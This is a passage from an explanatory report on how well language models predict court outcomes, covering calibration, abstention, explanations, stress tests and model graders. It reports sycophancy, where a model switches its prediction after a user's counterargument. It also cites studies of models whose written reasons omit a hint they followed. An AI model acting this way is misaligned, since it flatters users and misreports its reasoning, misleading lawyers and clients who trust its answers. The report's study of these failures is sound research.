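| DeepSeek-reasoner 3.1 | 87% | 74% | 46% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 82% | 77% |

GPT-5 nano appears the most resistant to persuasion when given arguments for both sides, but a single argument changed its decision in most trials. It probably could not identify the stronger of two opposing arguments, so its choices were closer to random. A single opposing argument seldom changed the decisions of the larger closed models, such as GPT-5.1, so they seem to assess the case independently of the arguments.

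Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision five times as often when the prompt included its own first answer followed by the user's counterargument. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user. A lawyer who disputes a chatbot's first prediction might therefore get a more welcome answer that is no more accurate.

Some persuasion is legitimate, because a good lawyer may raise a point that the judge would have missed. To test whether legal content affects who wins, Suttle and Lillis had two of the models argue against themselves, with only one side given the arguments from the real case. That side won 51% to 68% of the time across the eight comparisons, so legal content seems to have a small effect.

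Two law graduates also judged which of two arguments would be more persuasive. They agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs. Neither rated GPT-4o the worst advocate, although the judge models consistently did.

If a model is easily persuaded, that could add to leakage in tests on published judgments, provided the court describes the winning arguments more fully. Before a hearing, the model's prediction may depend on whose lawyer wrote the better brief. In the bus driver's case, the company could look more likely to win simply because it can afford a better lawyer.

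### Are the models' reasons sound?

A model that gives reasons seems easier to check than one that gives only a probability. Raina and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.4 on Strasbourg cases about freedom of expression. The court asks four questions in these cases:

1. Did the state interfere with the applicant's freedom of expression?
2. Did the interference have a basis in law?
3. Did it pursue a legitimate aim?
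4. Was it necessary in a democratic society?

One prompt gave no guidance on these steps, another listed them as written by an expert, and the last had the model work them out from the court's official guide. Three senior law students then compared the model's reasoning with the court's.

| Prompt | Steps present | Thoroughness of each step (out of 5) | Correct outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 96% | 3.95 | 82% |
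| Expert's steps | 100% | 4.45 | 77% |
| Court's guide | 99% | 4.22 | 77% |

The model nearly always covered the right steps, even without guidance, and never cited a nonexistent paragraph number. But its reasoning was often shallow, especially on whether the interference was necessary. Sometimes it reached no firm conclusion, or it relied on a national ruling that a higher court had overturned. Raina and colleagues conclude that the model does not yet fully reason in a legally meaningful way.

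Correct predictions scored only slightly higher for thorough reasoning than wrong ones, averaging 4.27 against 4.20, and the correlation between thoroughness and accuracy was only 0.08. With so few wrong predictions and most scores near the top of the scale, the study could have missed a modest link. Still, these results give lawyers little reason to treat a thorough explanation as evidence that the prediction is right.

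### The case for language models

Large language models have advantages when documents vary in format. They can accept a judgment with or without headings, so developers don't need a separate program to find its parts. Many can also read a very large file at once. In the war crimes experiment, some models received full trial judgments averaging 229,000 tokens, along with the precedent and the briefs. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) describes a growing body of research in which language models predict court decisions with increasing accuracy.

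Language models are also much cheaper to test than judges. The legal reasoning system in *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (2025) makes about ten model calls per case, which together cost 8 cents. Suttle and Lillis ran 24,000 trials in their main experiment, far more than any group of judges would agree to. Researchers can also show a model the same case twice without the first reading affecting the second.

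Human judges are inconsistent too. *The Judge Variable* (2025) cites a study that predicted outcomes from factors outside the law and concluded that the judges hearing a case strongly influence the decision. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) cites evidence that more attractive defendants have received milder outcomes in criminal cases. A fair test would therefore compare a model's inconsistency with that of judges deciding the same cases.

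However, agreement between models does not prove that they are right. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared how people and models graded Thai bar exam essays. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, three leading models scored 0.77 and the human examiners scored 0.36. But where the grading rules did not cover an issue and the examiners disagreed, 22 of the 26 models in the wider study matched the majority. None consistently reproduced the minority's reading, so the models' higher agreement may partly reflect a shared bias.

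Developers can reduce random variation by running a model several times and taking the most common answer. If a model gives its usual answer 70% of the time, a majority vote over five independent runs will give that answer about 84% of the time. Voting makes predictions more consistent, but it improves accuracy only if the usual answer tends to be right. Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the court in fewer than half of its answers on the 500 split appeals, so voting would probably have made many of its errors more consistent.

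## Can a system show when its prediction should not be trusted?

Running a model several times shows whether its answer is stable, but a stable answer can still be wrong. A system can also output a confidence score, withhold a prediction when that score is low, or give an explanation that a lawyer can check. These signals help only if they differ between correct and wrong predictions.

### Does 90% confidence mean 90% right?

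A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. About nine in ten of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence should be correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). A researcher sorts the predictions into groups by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (nᵢ / N) × |accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ|

N is the number of predictions and nᵢ the number in group i. Here is an invented example with 100 predictions:

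| Average confidence | Predictions | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 0.15 |
| 75% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 0.05 |
| 55% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 0 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.09, so confidence is off by 9 percentage points on average. A low ECE doesn't make a model useful. If a court dismisses 80% of appeals, a model that predicts dismissal with 80% confidence every time has an ECE of 0 but doesn't distinguish strong appeals from weak ones.

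Encoders trained on court outcomes tend to be overconfident. In *Through the Lens of Split Vote*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2024) trained a hierarchical model on Strasbourg cases to predict whether the court would find a violation of each article the applicant relied on. The model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.24. They then applied temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw score by a fixed number before converting it to a probability. They chose the number, 5.5, using cases from 2016 and 2017. With this scaling, a raw score of 3 gives a probability of 63% instead of 95%. On later cases, the scaling lowered the ECE to 0.03 without changing any of the predicted outcomes.

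A model's design can also affect its calibration. *Interpretable Low-Resource Legal Decision Making* (2022), a study of trademark disputes, reports an expected calibration error of 0.145 for a model that predicted the conclusion directly and 0.073 for one that also used intermediate findings.

Large language models have a similar problem. *Large Legal Fictions* (2024) found that the models of that time were overconfident on legal questions, especially complex ones. For *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026), Saka, who works for a legal AI company, asked Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 for the probability of a violation in each of 200 Strasbourg cases. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.16 for Claude and 0.21 for GPT-5.5. Half of the 200 cases had a violation, compared with about 90% in the full test set, so these figures may not hold for the court's normal mix of cases.

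### Long and truncated inputs

A long document can make a system more certain without giving it more evidence. Saka tested a method that scores each paragraph of the facts separately and then combines the scores as odds. It starts from the 90% violation rate, which is odds of about 8.8 to 1. For a paragraph with score p, it multiplies the odds by:

[p / (1 − p)] / 8.8

A neutral paragraph, with a score of 0.5, therefore divides the odds of a violation by 8.8. In one case, the national courts had rejected a man's paternity claim as too late without considering his reasons. Claude scored all nine paragraphs as leaning towards a violation, with scores between 0.56 and 0.97, and the court did find one. The plain average of these scores was 79%, but the formula turned them into a 12% probability of a violation. In 96% of cases with around 25 paragraphs, the formula gave a probability of 0.000.

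Averaging the scores avoids this fault, but no similar fix can restore text that the software has cut. In Khan and T's tests on artificial documents, Laya's average confidence was the same whether or not the software had removed the text needed for the answer. The calibration studies on Strasbourg cases did not compare full inputs with truncated ones, so there is little direct evidence on court outcomes. Developers therefore can't yet assume that confidence will fall when part of a judgment is missing.

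### Refusing to predict

A system can use its confidence to decide when to abstain. Coverage is the share of cases it answers.

Suppose a system is right in 780 of 1,000 cases. Its developer sets a threshold so that it answers only the 600 cases with the highest confidence scores, and it gets 540 of them right. Coverage falls from 100% to 60%, and accuracy on the answered cases rises from 78% to 90%. The system makes 60 errors instead of 220, but 240 of the 400 predictions it withholds would have been right.

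Abstaining avoids 160 errors but sends 400 cases to a lawyer, so it is worthwhile if an error costs more than 400 / 160 = 2.5 times as much as a review. For a single case, according to Saka, a system should answer only if its chance of being wrong is below the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. If an error costs ten times as much as a review, the system needs at least 90% confidence. An overconfident model will answer too often under this rule.

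Abstention also requires the model to be less confident in its wrong predictions than in its correct ones. *The Craft of Selective Prediction* (Santosh, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) compared 80 combinations of encoder, training method and confidence measure on Strasbourg cases. The best confidence measures came from Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the model many times with random parts of the network switched off and checks how much the answers vary. This takes much more computing time than running the model once and using the probability it gives.

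The most accurate encoders did not always have the most informative confidence scores. InCaseLawBERT, which was pre-trained on Indian and US judgments but none from Strasbourg, had the lowest macro-F1 of the five. Yet its confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than those of the other legal encoders of its size. Santosh and colleagues suggest that encoders pre-trained on Strasbourg text learned misleading patterns from it and became overconfident.

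Saka applied conformal prediction, which uses decided cases to set the thresholds so that the error rate should stay below a chosen limit. The guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the old ones, which may not hold after a change in the law. With a target of 95% accuracy, a system built on a simple word-frequency model gave predictions for 14% of 1,000 Strasbourg cases, and 96.8% of those predictions were correct. When Saka used a basic version of the method on the probabilities from Claude and GPT-5.5 in the 200-case sample, it caught only about 68% of their errors.

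Language models do not reliably abstain on their own. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tested models on science and mathematics questions with increasing penalties for wrong answers. As the penalty rose, the models' stated confidence stayed about as informative, but they did not use it to abstain.

Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, found similar behaviour in a legal task other than outcome prediction. Models had to choose which of several holdings (statements of what a court decided) a US opinion was citing. In 1,670 questions, the right answer was "none of these". Six language models, mostly small and on low reasoning settings, chose a holding in 38% to 86% of those questions. Jev, a model built to return probabilities instead of text, chose one in 30%, but it wrongly abstained in 26% of the questions that did have a correct holding, compared with under 8% for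 the language models.

### A reject option for Indian cases

Bhaskar, Gayen and colleagues (2024), in *Node Classification with Integrated Reject Option*, built a model for ILDC that can decline to make a prediction. They formed a network by linking each case to the cases it cites, and added 24,907 cases without outcome labels to provide more links. XLNet turned the text of each case into a vector. A graph attention network then adjusted each vector using the vectors of linked cases, with a learned weight for each link.

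One part of the model predicts the outcome, and another gives each case a score that determines whether the model answers. Training reduces the error rate on the answered cases and adds a penalty if coverage falls below a target c:

error on answered cases + 32 × max(0, c − coverage)²

Without the penalty, the model could reach a low error rate by answering only a few very easy cases. Bhaskar and colleagues then adjusted the threshold on separate validation cases. The last column below, calculated from their results, estimates the accuracy on the cases added at each step, assuming that the model still answers every case it answered at the previous level.

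| Coverage | Accuracy on answered cases | Estimated accuracy on the added cases |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97.6% | – |
| 60% | 94.9% | 82% |
| 70% | 90.6% | 64% |
| 80% | 86.0% | 54% |
| 90% | 81.9% | 49% |

The selection score separates easy cases from hard ones well. At 50% coverage, the model would answer about 758 of the 1,517 test cases and get about 19 wrong. By 80 to 90% coverage, its predictions on the added cases are no more accurate than a coin toss.

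In a second version, "reject" is a third possible answer with its own penalty. This version was 87.2% accurate at 67% coverage, worse than the first version's 90.6% at 70%. The second version generally did better on three collections of scientific papers, so the choice between the two versions needs testing on legal data.

These figures do not show how well the method would work before a hearing. ILDC texts include the court's reasoning, and the citations come from finished judgments. Bhaskar and colleagues also ignored the direction of the citation links, so a prediction can use information from later cases that cite the judgment, and a pending appeal has no such citations.

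In one example from Bhaskar and colleagues, the model confidently and correctly predicted that a man convicted of stealing a gold chain would win his appeal. They highlighted the text that contributed most to the prediction, using only the last 512 tokens. The highlighted text included a remark that the owner could hardly have failed to notice the theft, which was part of the court's reasons for acquitting the man. The model was right even though "not" often appears as "number" in the same passage, probably another result of ILDC's faulty expansion of abbreviations.

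### Finding the passages behind a prediction

Malik and colleagues' method of hiding one chunk of a judgment at a time, known as occlusion, can also explain a single prediction. A program gives each chunk c a score equal to the fall in the probability of the predicted outcome:

s(c) = p(all chunks) − p(all chunks except c)

The model outputs σ, the probability that the appeal succeeds. The probability of the predicted outcome, p, is σ for "accepted" and 1 − σ for "rejected". In the bus driver's case, suppose σ is 0.20, so the model predicts with 80% confidence that the company's appeal will fail. Hiding the chunk about the missing maintenance records raises σ to 0.45. This lowers the probability of "rejected" from 0.80 to 0.55, so the chunk's score is 0.25.

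The program keeps the chunks with positive scores and repeats the occlusion within them, hiding one sentence at a time. It divides each sentence's effect by the sentence's length and selects about the top 40% of sentences in each chunk. Occlusion can miss a decisive point that appears twice in the judgment, because hiding one mention leaves the other in place.

Malik and colleagues compared the text their system selected with the passages five legal experts marked in 56 cases. Jaccard similarity, the shared text divided by all the text that either the system or the experts selected, was only 0.32 to 0.33. ROUGE-L, which measures matching sequences of words, ranged from 0.41 to 0.44.

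Agreement is much higher when measured as the share of the shorter selection that also appears in the longer one, reaching up to 83%. However, a long selection will contain much of a short one even if the two people or programs disagree about what matters, and for the expert with the 83% score, one selection was more than twice as long as the other.

The five experts did not fully agree with each other either, so no program could match all of them perfectly. Three marked a broad range of reasons, including procedural ones, while the other two often marked only the minimum needed to reach the result.

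An explanation that overlaps little with the experts' may still be accurate, because the model may have relied on something a lawyer would ignore. T.Y.S.S and colleagues raised the overlap on Strasbourg cases by training the model to ignore confounders, which changed the model as well as its explanation.

*SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) distinguishes whether an explanation looks reasonable to a person (plausibility) from whether it reflects how the model reached its answer (faithfulness). Researchers can test highlighted text for faithfulness in two ways. The model should make the same prediction when given only the highlighted passages, and its prediction should change or become much less certain without them.

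### How lawyers rate written explanations

A language model can write out its reasons instead of highlighting text. In the 2024 study that added more and more of each judgment to the prompt, Nigam and colleagues asked three legal experts to rate 25 explanations by GPT-3.5 Turbo. The experts scored the explanations from 1 to 5 on clarity (how easy the reasoning was to follow) and linking (how well it supported the predicted outcome).

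| Input | Clarity | Linking |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 3.13 | 3.66 |
| Facts, with step-by-step prompt | 3.20 | 3.73 |
| Facts, law, lower-court rulings and arguments | 3.47 | 4.00 |
| The same, with step-by-step prompt | 3.73 | 4.27 |

The experts agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.64 for clarity and 0.70 for linking. But every average is close to a multiple of one fifteenth, which suggests that each comes from only about 15 ratings. A high linking score also doesn't mean that the prediction is right, because a model can produce consistent reasoning for a wrong result.

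PredEx, a much larger collection, contains 15,222 judgments from India's Supreme Court and high courts. *Legal Judgment Reimagined* (Nigam, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) reports that ten annotators, mostly third- and fourth-year law students, marked the passages that gave the judges' reasons. Each judgment had a single annotator, and senior experts resolved doubtful points.

Asking for an explanation made the predictions worse. Llama-2-7B was 57.3% accurate when it only predicted the outcome and 50.3% accurate when it also explained its answer. Half of the test appeals had succeeded, so 50.3% is about what guessing would achieve. RoBERTa, which gave no explanation, reached 78.2%.

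An expert nevertheless gave Llama's explanations an average of 3.06 out of 5 on a sample of 50 cases. A version trained on PredEx explanations matched the annotators' wording much more closely (ROUGE-L of 0.44 against 0.21), but its average rating was lower, at 2.84. Similar wording is therefore a poor substitute for an expert's opinion. On 54 ILDC cases, the trained version had the higher average rating according to the individual scores, 3.65 against 3.30, but the paper's table of averages swaps the two figures.

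Length limits probably made the explanations worse. The training examples used only the last 1,000 words of each judgment, while the average document had about 3,400 words (4,500 tokens). The trained model could write at most 512 tokens and often stopped before finishing its answer. These models are old and small, and current ones write far better explanations.

Using a language model to rate explanations would be cheaper than paying lawyers. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) tested this on 30 Strasbourg cases. Some models' ratings agreed fairly well with a legal expert's, but the sample was too small for the result to be reliable, and ratings of the same document often differed between models.

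### Do the written reasons match the real ones?

A model can write a convincing explanation that leaves out what changed its answer. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers put a hint in the prompt. The models, including recent ones trained to reason at length, often followed the hint without mentioning it in their reasoning.

*Walk the Talk?* (2025) used a more general test, comparing the concepts in a question that most affected a model's answer with the concepts in the model's explanation. Across three language models, it found explanations that were plausible but unfaithful, and it warns that these can make users overconfident.

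One reason for the mismatch, according to *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), is that a model generates its explanation as text, just as it generates its answer, and has no record of how it reached that answer. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer, as may have happened with Llama on PredEx. The paper argues that existing tests of faithfulness do not suit such explanations, so a low score does not prove that an explanation is unfaithful.

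There is also evidence that a model's written explanation can reveal something about how the model decides, even if the explanation omits an important influence. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models predicted how a model would answer related questions, with and without its explanation. The explanations made these predictions 4 to 11 percentage points more accurate. For the best models, they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions.

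None of this work on written reasons tested predictions of court judgments. A similar test for court judgments could remove the fact that an explanation relies on and check whether the prediction changes, running the system several times with and without that fact to allow for random variation.

### What a lawyer can learn about one case

Suppose the driver's lawyer enters her documents and the system predicts "dismissed" with 90% confidence, which would mean the driver keeps her job. If the system is well calibrated on similar documents, about nine in ten such predictions are right, but the lawyer can't tell whether this one is.

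A model can also be well calibrated on average but less well calibrated for some groups of cases. After temperature scaling, the model that Xu and colleagues tested had an expected calibration error of 0.03 when the judges were unanimous and 0.08 when they were divided. A lawyer can't tell in advance which figure applies, because the judges haven't yet voted. A confidence of 60% also doesn't mean that 60% of the judges would vote that way. On unanimous decisions, temperature scaling moved the model's probabilities further from the judges' votes.

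When the system chooses to answer, the user gets some reassurance, but less if the case would have a rare outcome. In Saka's tests, errors among "no violation" predictions exceeded the promised limit in 46% of trials, because there were too few such cases to set a reliable threshold. When the system refuses to answer, the user has to rely on their own analysis. The system may have refused because it has seen few similar cases, so a refusal doesn't mean that the two sides have equal chances.

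If a system highlights the text behind its prediction, a reader can check whether that text supports it. If the system highlights a passage about a company's missing maintenance records, the reader can look for evidence that the company did keep them. If it highlights a paragraph number or a standard phrase, the reader has good reason to ignore the prediction.

She can treat a written explanation as a list of points to check against the case file and the law. If missing records are the deciding factor in the explanation, she can delete every mention of them from the input and run the system again. A changed prediction would suggest that the model relied on those mentions. If the prediction stays the same, either the model had other sufficient grounds or the explanation did not describe the actual basis for the prediction.

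## What tests should a system pass before anyone relies on it?

A confidence score or a highlighted passage helps with one case only if someone has already measured how the system performs on similar cases. Published accuracy figures rarely provide that, because most studies tested their models on text that courts wrote after deciding. Anyone planning to rely on a system would need to test it again, in roughly this order:

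1. Name the user and the moment of use. These determine which documents exist and which errors matter.
2. Test on the documents that user would have at that moment. A score on any other text measures a different task.
3. Train on earlier cases and test on later ones, since a real forecast always concerns a later case.
4. Compare the system with simple rules, such as always predicting the most common outcome. If it can't beat them, it adds nothing.
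5. Report errors separately for each outcome, because an average can hide a model that never finds the rare one.
6. Record predictions for pending cases and wait for the rulings. A result that doesn't exist yet can't leak into the input.

No study seems to have taken all six steps. Lera and colleagues came close. They forecast US civil cases from the record so far, split the cases by date and compared their results with a simple baseline, but all the cases had already ended.

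### Who will use it, and with which documents?

Medvedeva and McBride end their survey with a checklist for developers. The table applies its five headings to the bus driver's case.

| Heading | What the developer has to settle | The driver's case |
|---|---|---|
| End-user | Who will use the system | The driver's lawyer |
| Application | Its purpose, and the stage of the case at which it is used | Advice on settling, a month before the High Court hearing |
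| Data | Whether the test set mirrors what that user has at that stage | The tribunal's ruling, the company's grounds of appeal and the driver's reply |
| Explainability | Whether predictions need explanations, and of what kind | Useful but not essential, since the lawyer gives her own reasons |
| Ethics | Possible benefits and harms to individuals, the law and society | A wrong "dismissed" could lead the driver to refuse a fair offer |

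The checklist does not cover splits by date, baselines or errors by outcome, so a developer needs more than this to plan a test.

The tests a system should pass depend on who will use it. Medvedeva and McBride think a person without a lawyer would need an explanation grounded in law to make sense of a prediction. ADELE is a research website where users enter their own claims and receive predictions for Italian and Bulgarian VAT cases. Medvedeva and McBride criticise it because its developers had neither trained nor tested it on claims that users wrote.

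Claims written by people without lawyers can be very different from those lawyers write. Lou and Shin cite a survey of US federal chief judges and court clerks, who complained of filings that were hard to read, left out material information or buried the important facts. They also describe an experiment in which lay people and trained lawyers drafted claims from the same facts on a mock court website. Retired judges rated the lay claims lower overall, without knowing who had written each claim.

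A developer could reuse that design by entering both versions of each claim into the prediction system. The difference in accuracy would show how much worse the system works for someone without a lawyer. Nobody appears to have tried this with judgment prediction.

### Later cases, simple rules and rare outcomes

Splitting cases by filing date, as Lera and colleagues did, can still let later information into the training data. A case filed in 2015 may have ended in 2020, after the first test cases were filed. A stricter test would train only on cases that had ended by the date of the forecast.

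The test period may also contain too many quick cases, because slow ones filed near the end of the collection period haven't finished. This may be why Lera and colleagues' test cases averaged 7.0 documents, compared with 8.4 for their training cases.

A Chinese dataset of appeals shows why the baseline must match the real mix of outcomes. *AppellateGen* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) pairs 7,351 first-instance judgments with the rulings on appeal. The appeal courts affirmed 89.3% of the judgments, so always predicting "affirmed" would be right 89.3% of the time. On the paper's test set of 500 affirmed and 500 reversed cases, the same strategy would be right half the time. The best system tested was right 67.2% of the time on that set.

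The next table shows estimated results for that system on 1,000 appeals with the real mix of outcomes, assuming it is equally accurate for both.

| | Court reversed | Court affirmed |
|---|---|---|
| System predicted "reversed" | 72 | 293 |
| System predicted "affirmed" | 35 | 600 |

It would still be right 67% of the time, but always predicting "affirmed" would be right 89% of the time. Only 72 of its 365 predicted reversals, or 20%, would be correct. That is better than the 11% chance of reversal for a randomly chosen appeal, but a client who heard "reversed" from a system advertised as 67% accurate would probably be far too hopeful. The real figures could be worse, because the system's input included new facts taken from the appeal judgment itself.

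A system should also be tested over several runs, because its accuracy can vary between them. Yang and colleagues ran a smaller version of their system three times and got accuracies of 64.9%, 58.4% and 66.5%, an average of 63.3%. Their main results table lists the highest, 66.5%.

People can also serve as a simple baseline. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study that found COMPAS, a widely used US tool for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, was no more accurate than people with no background in criminal justice.

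### Result, reasoning and trustworthiness

A system can predict the right outcome for bad reasons, or score well on average while treating similar defendants differently. Hu and colleagues therefore separate three dimensions in their January 2026 review of how researchers evaluate legal language models, and discuss one well-known benchmark for each.

| Dimension | Question | Benchmark | Main weaknesses |
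|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Is the output correct? | LexEval, with 14,150 questions on Chinese law | Relies on exam-style questions, and models may have seen the public ones in training |
| Reasoning | Do the steps follow from real law and the facts? | LegalBench, with 162 tasks | Scores long chains of reasoning too simply, and suits common-law systems best |
| Trustworthiness | Is the system fair, robust and safe? | JudiFair, with 177,100 case versions | Covers only fairness, and only in China |

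JudiFair starts from 1,100 judicial documents and changes one detail at a time, such as the defendant's sex. It then checks whether the sentence a model gives changes, whether the changes favour one group, and whether the model's errors are larger for some groups than for others. The last check matters for prediction too, because a system that is 80% accurate overall may be much less accurate for some groups, such as claimants without lawyers.

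Hu and colleagues write that real cases contain redundant information and ambiguous facts, which existing benchmarks mostly leave out. High scores on these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence of how well a system would handle a messy case file.

### A format stress test

JudiFair's method of changing one detail at a time would also work for format. In the proposed test, a developer would take one set of cases, make several versions of each that differ only in format, and count how many predictions change.

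| Change | Example | Should the prediction flip? |
|---|---|---|
| Remove headings | Delete section titles and paragraph numbers | No |
| Reorder sections | Put the driver's reply before the company's grounds of appeal | No |
| Add scanning errors | Turn "m" into "rn" in some words | No |
| Lengthen the facts | Add shift rosters and timetables that nobody disputes | No |
| Shorten the input | Keep only the first 2,048 tokens | Perhaps, but the system should warn the user |
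| Change a decisive fact | Give the company complete maintenance records | Often |

The last change is there because a model that always answers "dismissed" would pass every test of stability. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Changes Matter?*, argue that legal models should ignore irrelevant changes and respond to relevant ones. For irrelevant changes, they measure invariance:

invariance = pairs with the same prediction / all pairs

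The flip rate is 1 minus this number. A developer should also run the unchanged text twice, since some language models give different answers to the same prompt.

Suppose 12 of 300 predictions (4%) flip when the developer reruns the same text, and 33 (11%) flip when the developer removes the headings. Removing the headings probably accounts for about 7 of those 11 percentage points. If 18 of the 33 flips went from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right, accuracy would fall by only 1 point, so comparing accuracy alone would miss most of the instability. A lawyer should also check a sample of the edited files, because moving a paragraph can change what "the above conduct" refers to.

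Researchers have carried out parts of this test. Deleting paragraph numbers from Strasbourg cases sharply lowered an older encoder's score. Lou and Shin added irrelevant sentences and typing errors to law exam questions. They made the errors by deleting letters, swapping neighbouring letters or replacing a letter with one from a nearby key. Several of GPT-4.1 nano's answers began with a remark about a likely typo, but flagging an error did not guarantee a correct answer.

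Chen and colleagues built 8,000 test cases from short Chinese criminal fact patterns and asked models which statutes applied. When the facts changed in ways that mattered, GPT-5.2 scored 0.74 out of 1 for changing its prediction. When they added misleading material, such as an inapplicable statute or an instruction to reach a certain verdict, GPT-5.2 kept exactly the same set of statutes in only 6% of pairs of original and altered cases. The researchers' own system, which uses logic software to check each statute's conditions, did so in 26%.

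Those figures don't measure the effect of layout changes. Chen and colleagues list rewording, reordering and padding among the changes that a model should ignore, but their reported scores for irrelevant changes come from adding material designed to mislead. Adding or dropping even one statute also counted as a change.

The best recent evidence on noisy text comes from language models that grade other models' answers. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) measured how often their verdicts flipped at a realistic level of noise. With a single kind of noise, about 2% of verdicts flipped for a GPT model, and about 12% flipped for a Llama model when the noise was informal filler words. Verdicts from newer or larger models tended to flip less often. In every model, the most flips came from combining typing errors, punctuation errors and informal wording. A stress test should therefore include some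 files with several faults at once, as a badly scanned old judgment would have.

A developer could test whether layout affects predictions by using the edits in *Judge Reliability Harness*, which add or remove blank lines, insert runs of spaces and indent lines without changing the words. Nobody seems to have tested the whole set of changes on a current model that predicts court outcomes.

### Results by length and court

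A single average can hide the cases a particular user cares about. Here are invented results for 1,000 test cases:

| | Up to 5,000 tokens | Over 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court | 540 of 600 right (90%) | 70 of 100 right (70%) |
| Tribunals | 160 of 200 right (80%) | 50 of 100 right (50%) |

The overall accuracy is 82%, but predictions for long tribunal files are no better than chance if the two outcomes are equally common. With 100 cases per group, each group's accuracy has a margin of error of 9 or 10 points, so a developer needs several hundred cases per group to detect small differences between groups.

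A system may be less accurate on long files because they come from harder disputes, rather than because of their length. Lera and colleagues found that US cases that last longer are harder to predict from the start, before the record has grown. The stress test helps separate the two explanations, because adding irrelevant text to a short file lengthens it without changing the dispute.

The same study found state-court cases more predictable than federal ones. Tort cases, such as injury claims, were the most predictable, while business, intellectual-property and property disputes were among the least. "Predictable" here means that the model put most of its probability on one outcome. This measures the model's certainty rather than its accuracy, so a court or law firm would still need to check how often its predictions are correct in each group.

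A developer should also state whether the test results count each case once or each document once. In Lera and colleagues' data, plaintiffs lost 44% of cases and settled 34%, yet always predicting a settlement was right for 45% of the test documents. This may be because cases that settle have more filings, or because settlements became more common in later years. A lawyer with one client probably wants each case to count equally.

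Test results from elsewhere are a poor substitute for local ones. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that US courts use in bail decisions. Its developers trained it on 1.5 million cases from across the country, but the rate of violent reoffending in Cook County, Illinois, was a tenth of the rate in that data. The tool predicts defendants' behaviour rather than court rulings, but a model trained on one court's appeals could go wrong in the same way in a court that allows far fewer.

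### Does the 94% human score set a standard?

Malik and colleagues' best model was 78% accurate on ILDC, while five legal experts averaged 94%. The experts, a law professor and students at an Indian national law school, all read the same 56 judgments and each predicted between 50 and 55 of them correctly.

Such a small sample leaves a wide margin. One standard way to calculate a 95% interval, the Wilson method, uses the share correct (p), the number of cases (n) and z = 1.96:

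[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 53/56 = 0.946 and n = 56, this gives:

(0.981 ± 0.068) / 1.069 = 0.85 to 0.98

An expert with this score could therefore have a true accuracy anywhere from about 85% to 98% on similar judgments. All five experts read the same 56 cases, so their answers can't be treated as 280 independent cases. The interval also doesn't account for how typical these experts were. The comparison with the model is uneven too, because the model's 78% comes from 1,517 cases rather than 56.

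ILDC texts still contain the court's reasons, so the experts' 94% would not be a benchmark for forecasting even with a larger sample. Their task was closer to inferring a conclusion from the reasons for it than to advising a client before a hearing. The score is useful as a rough ceiling for outcome classification on ILDC, and it shows that a trained reader can usually tell the result from the remaining text.

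People do much worse when the text reveals less about the outcome. The law students who read only the facts of Strasbourg fair-trial cases were right 51% of the time. The Brazilian appeals model that Medvedeva and McBride cite had an MCC of only 0.37, yet it did better than human experts, according to its study's title.

A fair human baseline would come from lawyers who practise in the court concerned. Before the ruling, they would read the same documents as the system and give a probability as well as an answer.

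### Can a language model do the grading?

Software can usually check a predicted outcome against the court's order. Explanations and draft judgments need a grader who understands law, but lawyers are expensive, so many researchers use a language model to grade them instead.

Yang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 score draft appeal judgments from 0 to 5 on their verdict, facts, use of law and reasoning. Four legal experts reviewed 50 of the cases. The model's rankings of the drafts correlated with the experts' at 0.77 for verdicts, 0.71 for reasoning, 0.63 for use of law and 0.45 for facts. We cannot tell from these correlations whether the model scores too generously, because adding a point to every score leaves the ranking the same.

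On outcomes, the agreement between DeepSeek and the experts had a kappa of 0.452. Yang and colleagues call this "substantial", but on the scale that researchers commonly use, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate". If affirmed and reversed cases were equally common in the sample, the share of cases on which they agreed, A, follows from:

(A − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.452

The agreement rate, A, is therefore about 73%, so DeepSeek and the experts disagreed in roughly 14 of the 50 cases. That is a lot for a basic question like whether the ruling was affirmed or reversed. With only 50 cases, the true kappa could be from about 0.2 to 0.7.

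DeepSeek-V3.2 had also labelled the outcomes in the dataset, and experts reviewed only the 5% of labels it was least confident about. If it consistently misreads one kind of ruling, the same mistake could affect both the labels and the grades.

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), a Polish study, also found large differences between human and automatic grades. Three models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. The examining committee noted that GPT-4.1's rulings could look professionally drafted to a non-expert. Across the models, facts were correct 72% of the time but legal reasoning less than 40% of the time. A grader that rewards style could easily miss the weaker legal reasoning.

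Language models used as graders also need testing. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 of them on four general tasks and found that rewording the prompt nearly always reduced agreement more than repeating the same prompt did. Newer models may grade legal work better, but developers have to show that for their own task. They could reasonably have lawyers grade a sample from every outcome, court and length group, and use a language model for the rest only if its grades on the sample closely match the lawyers' grades.

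### A trial on pending cases

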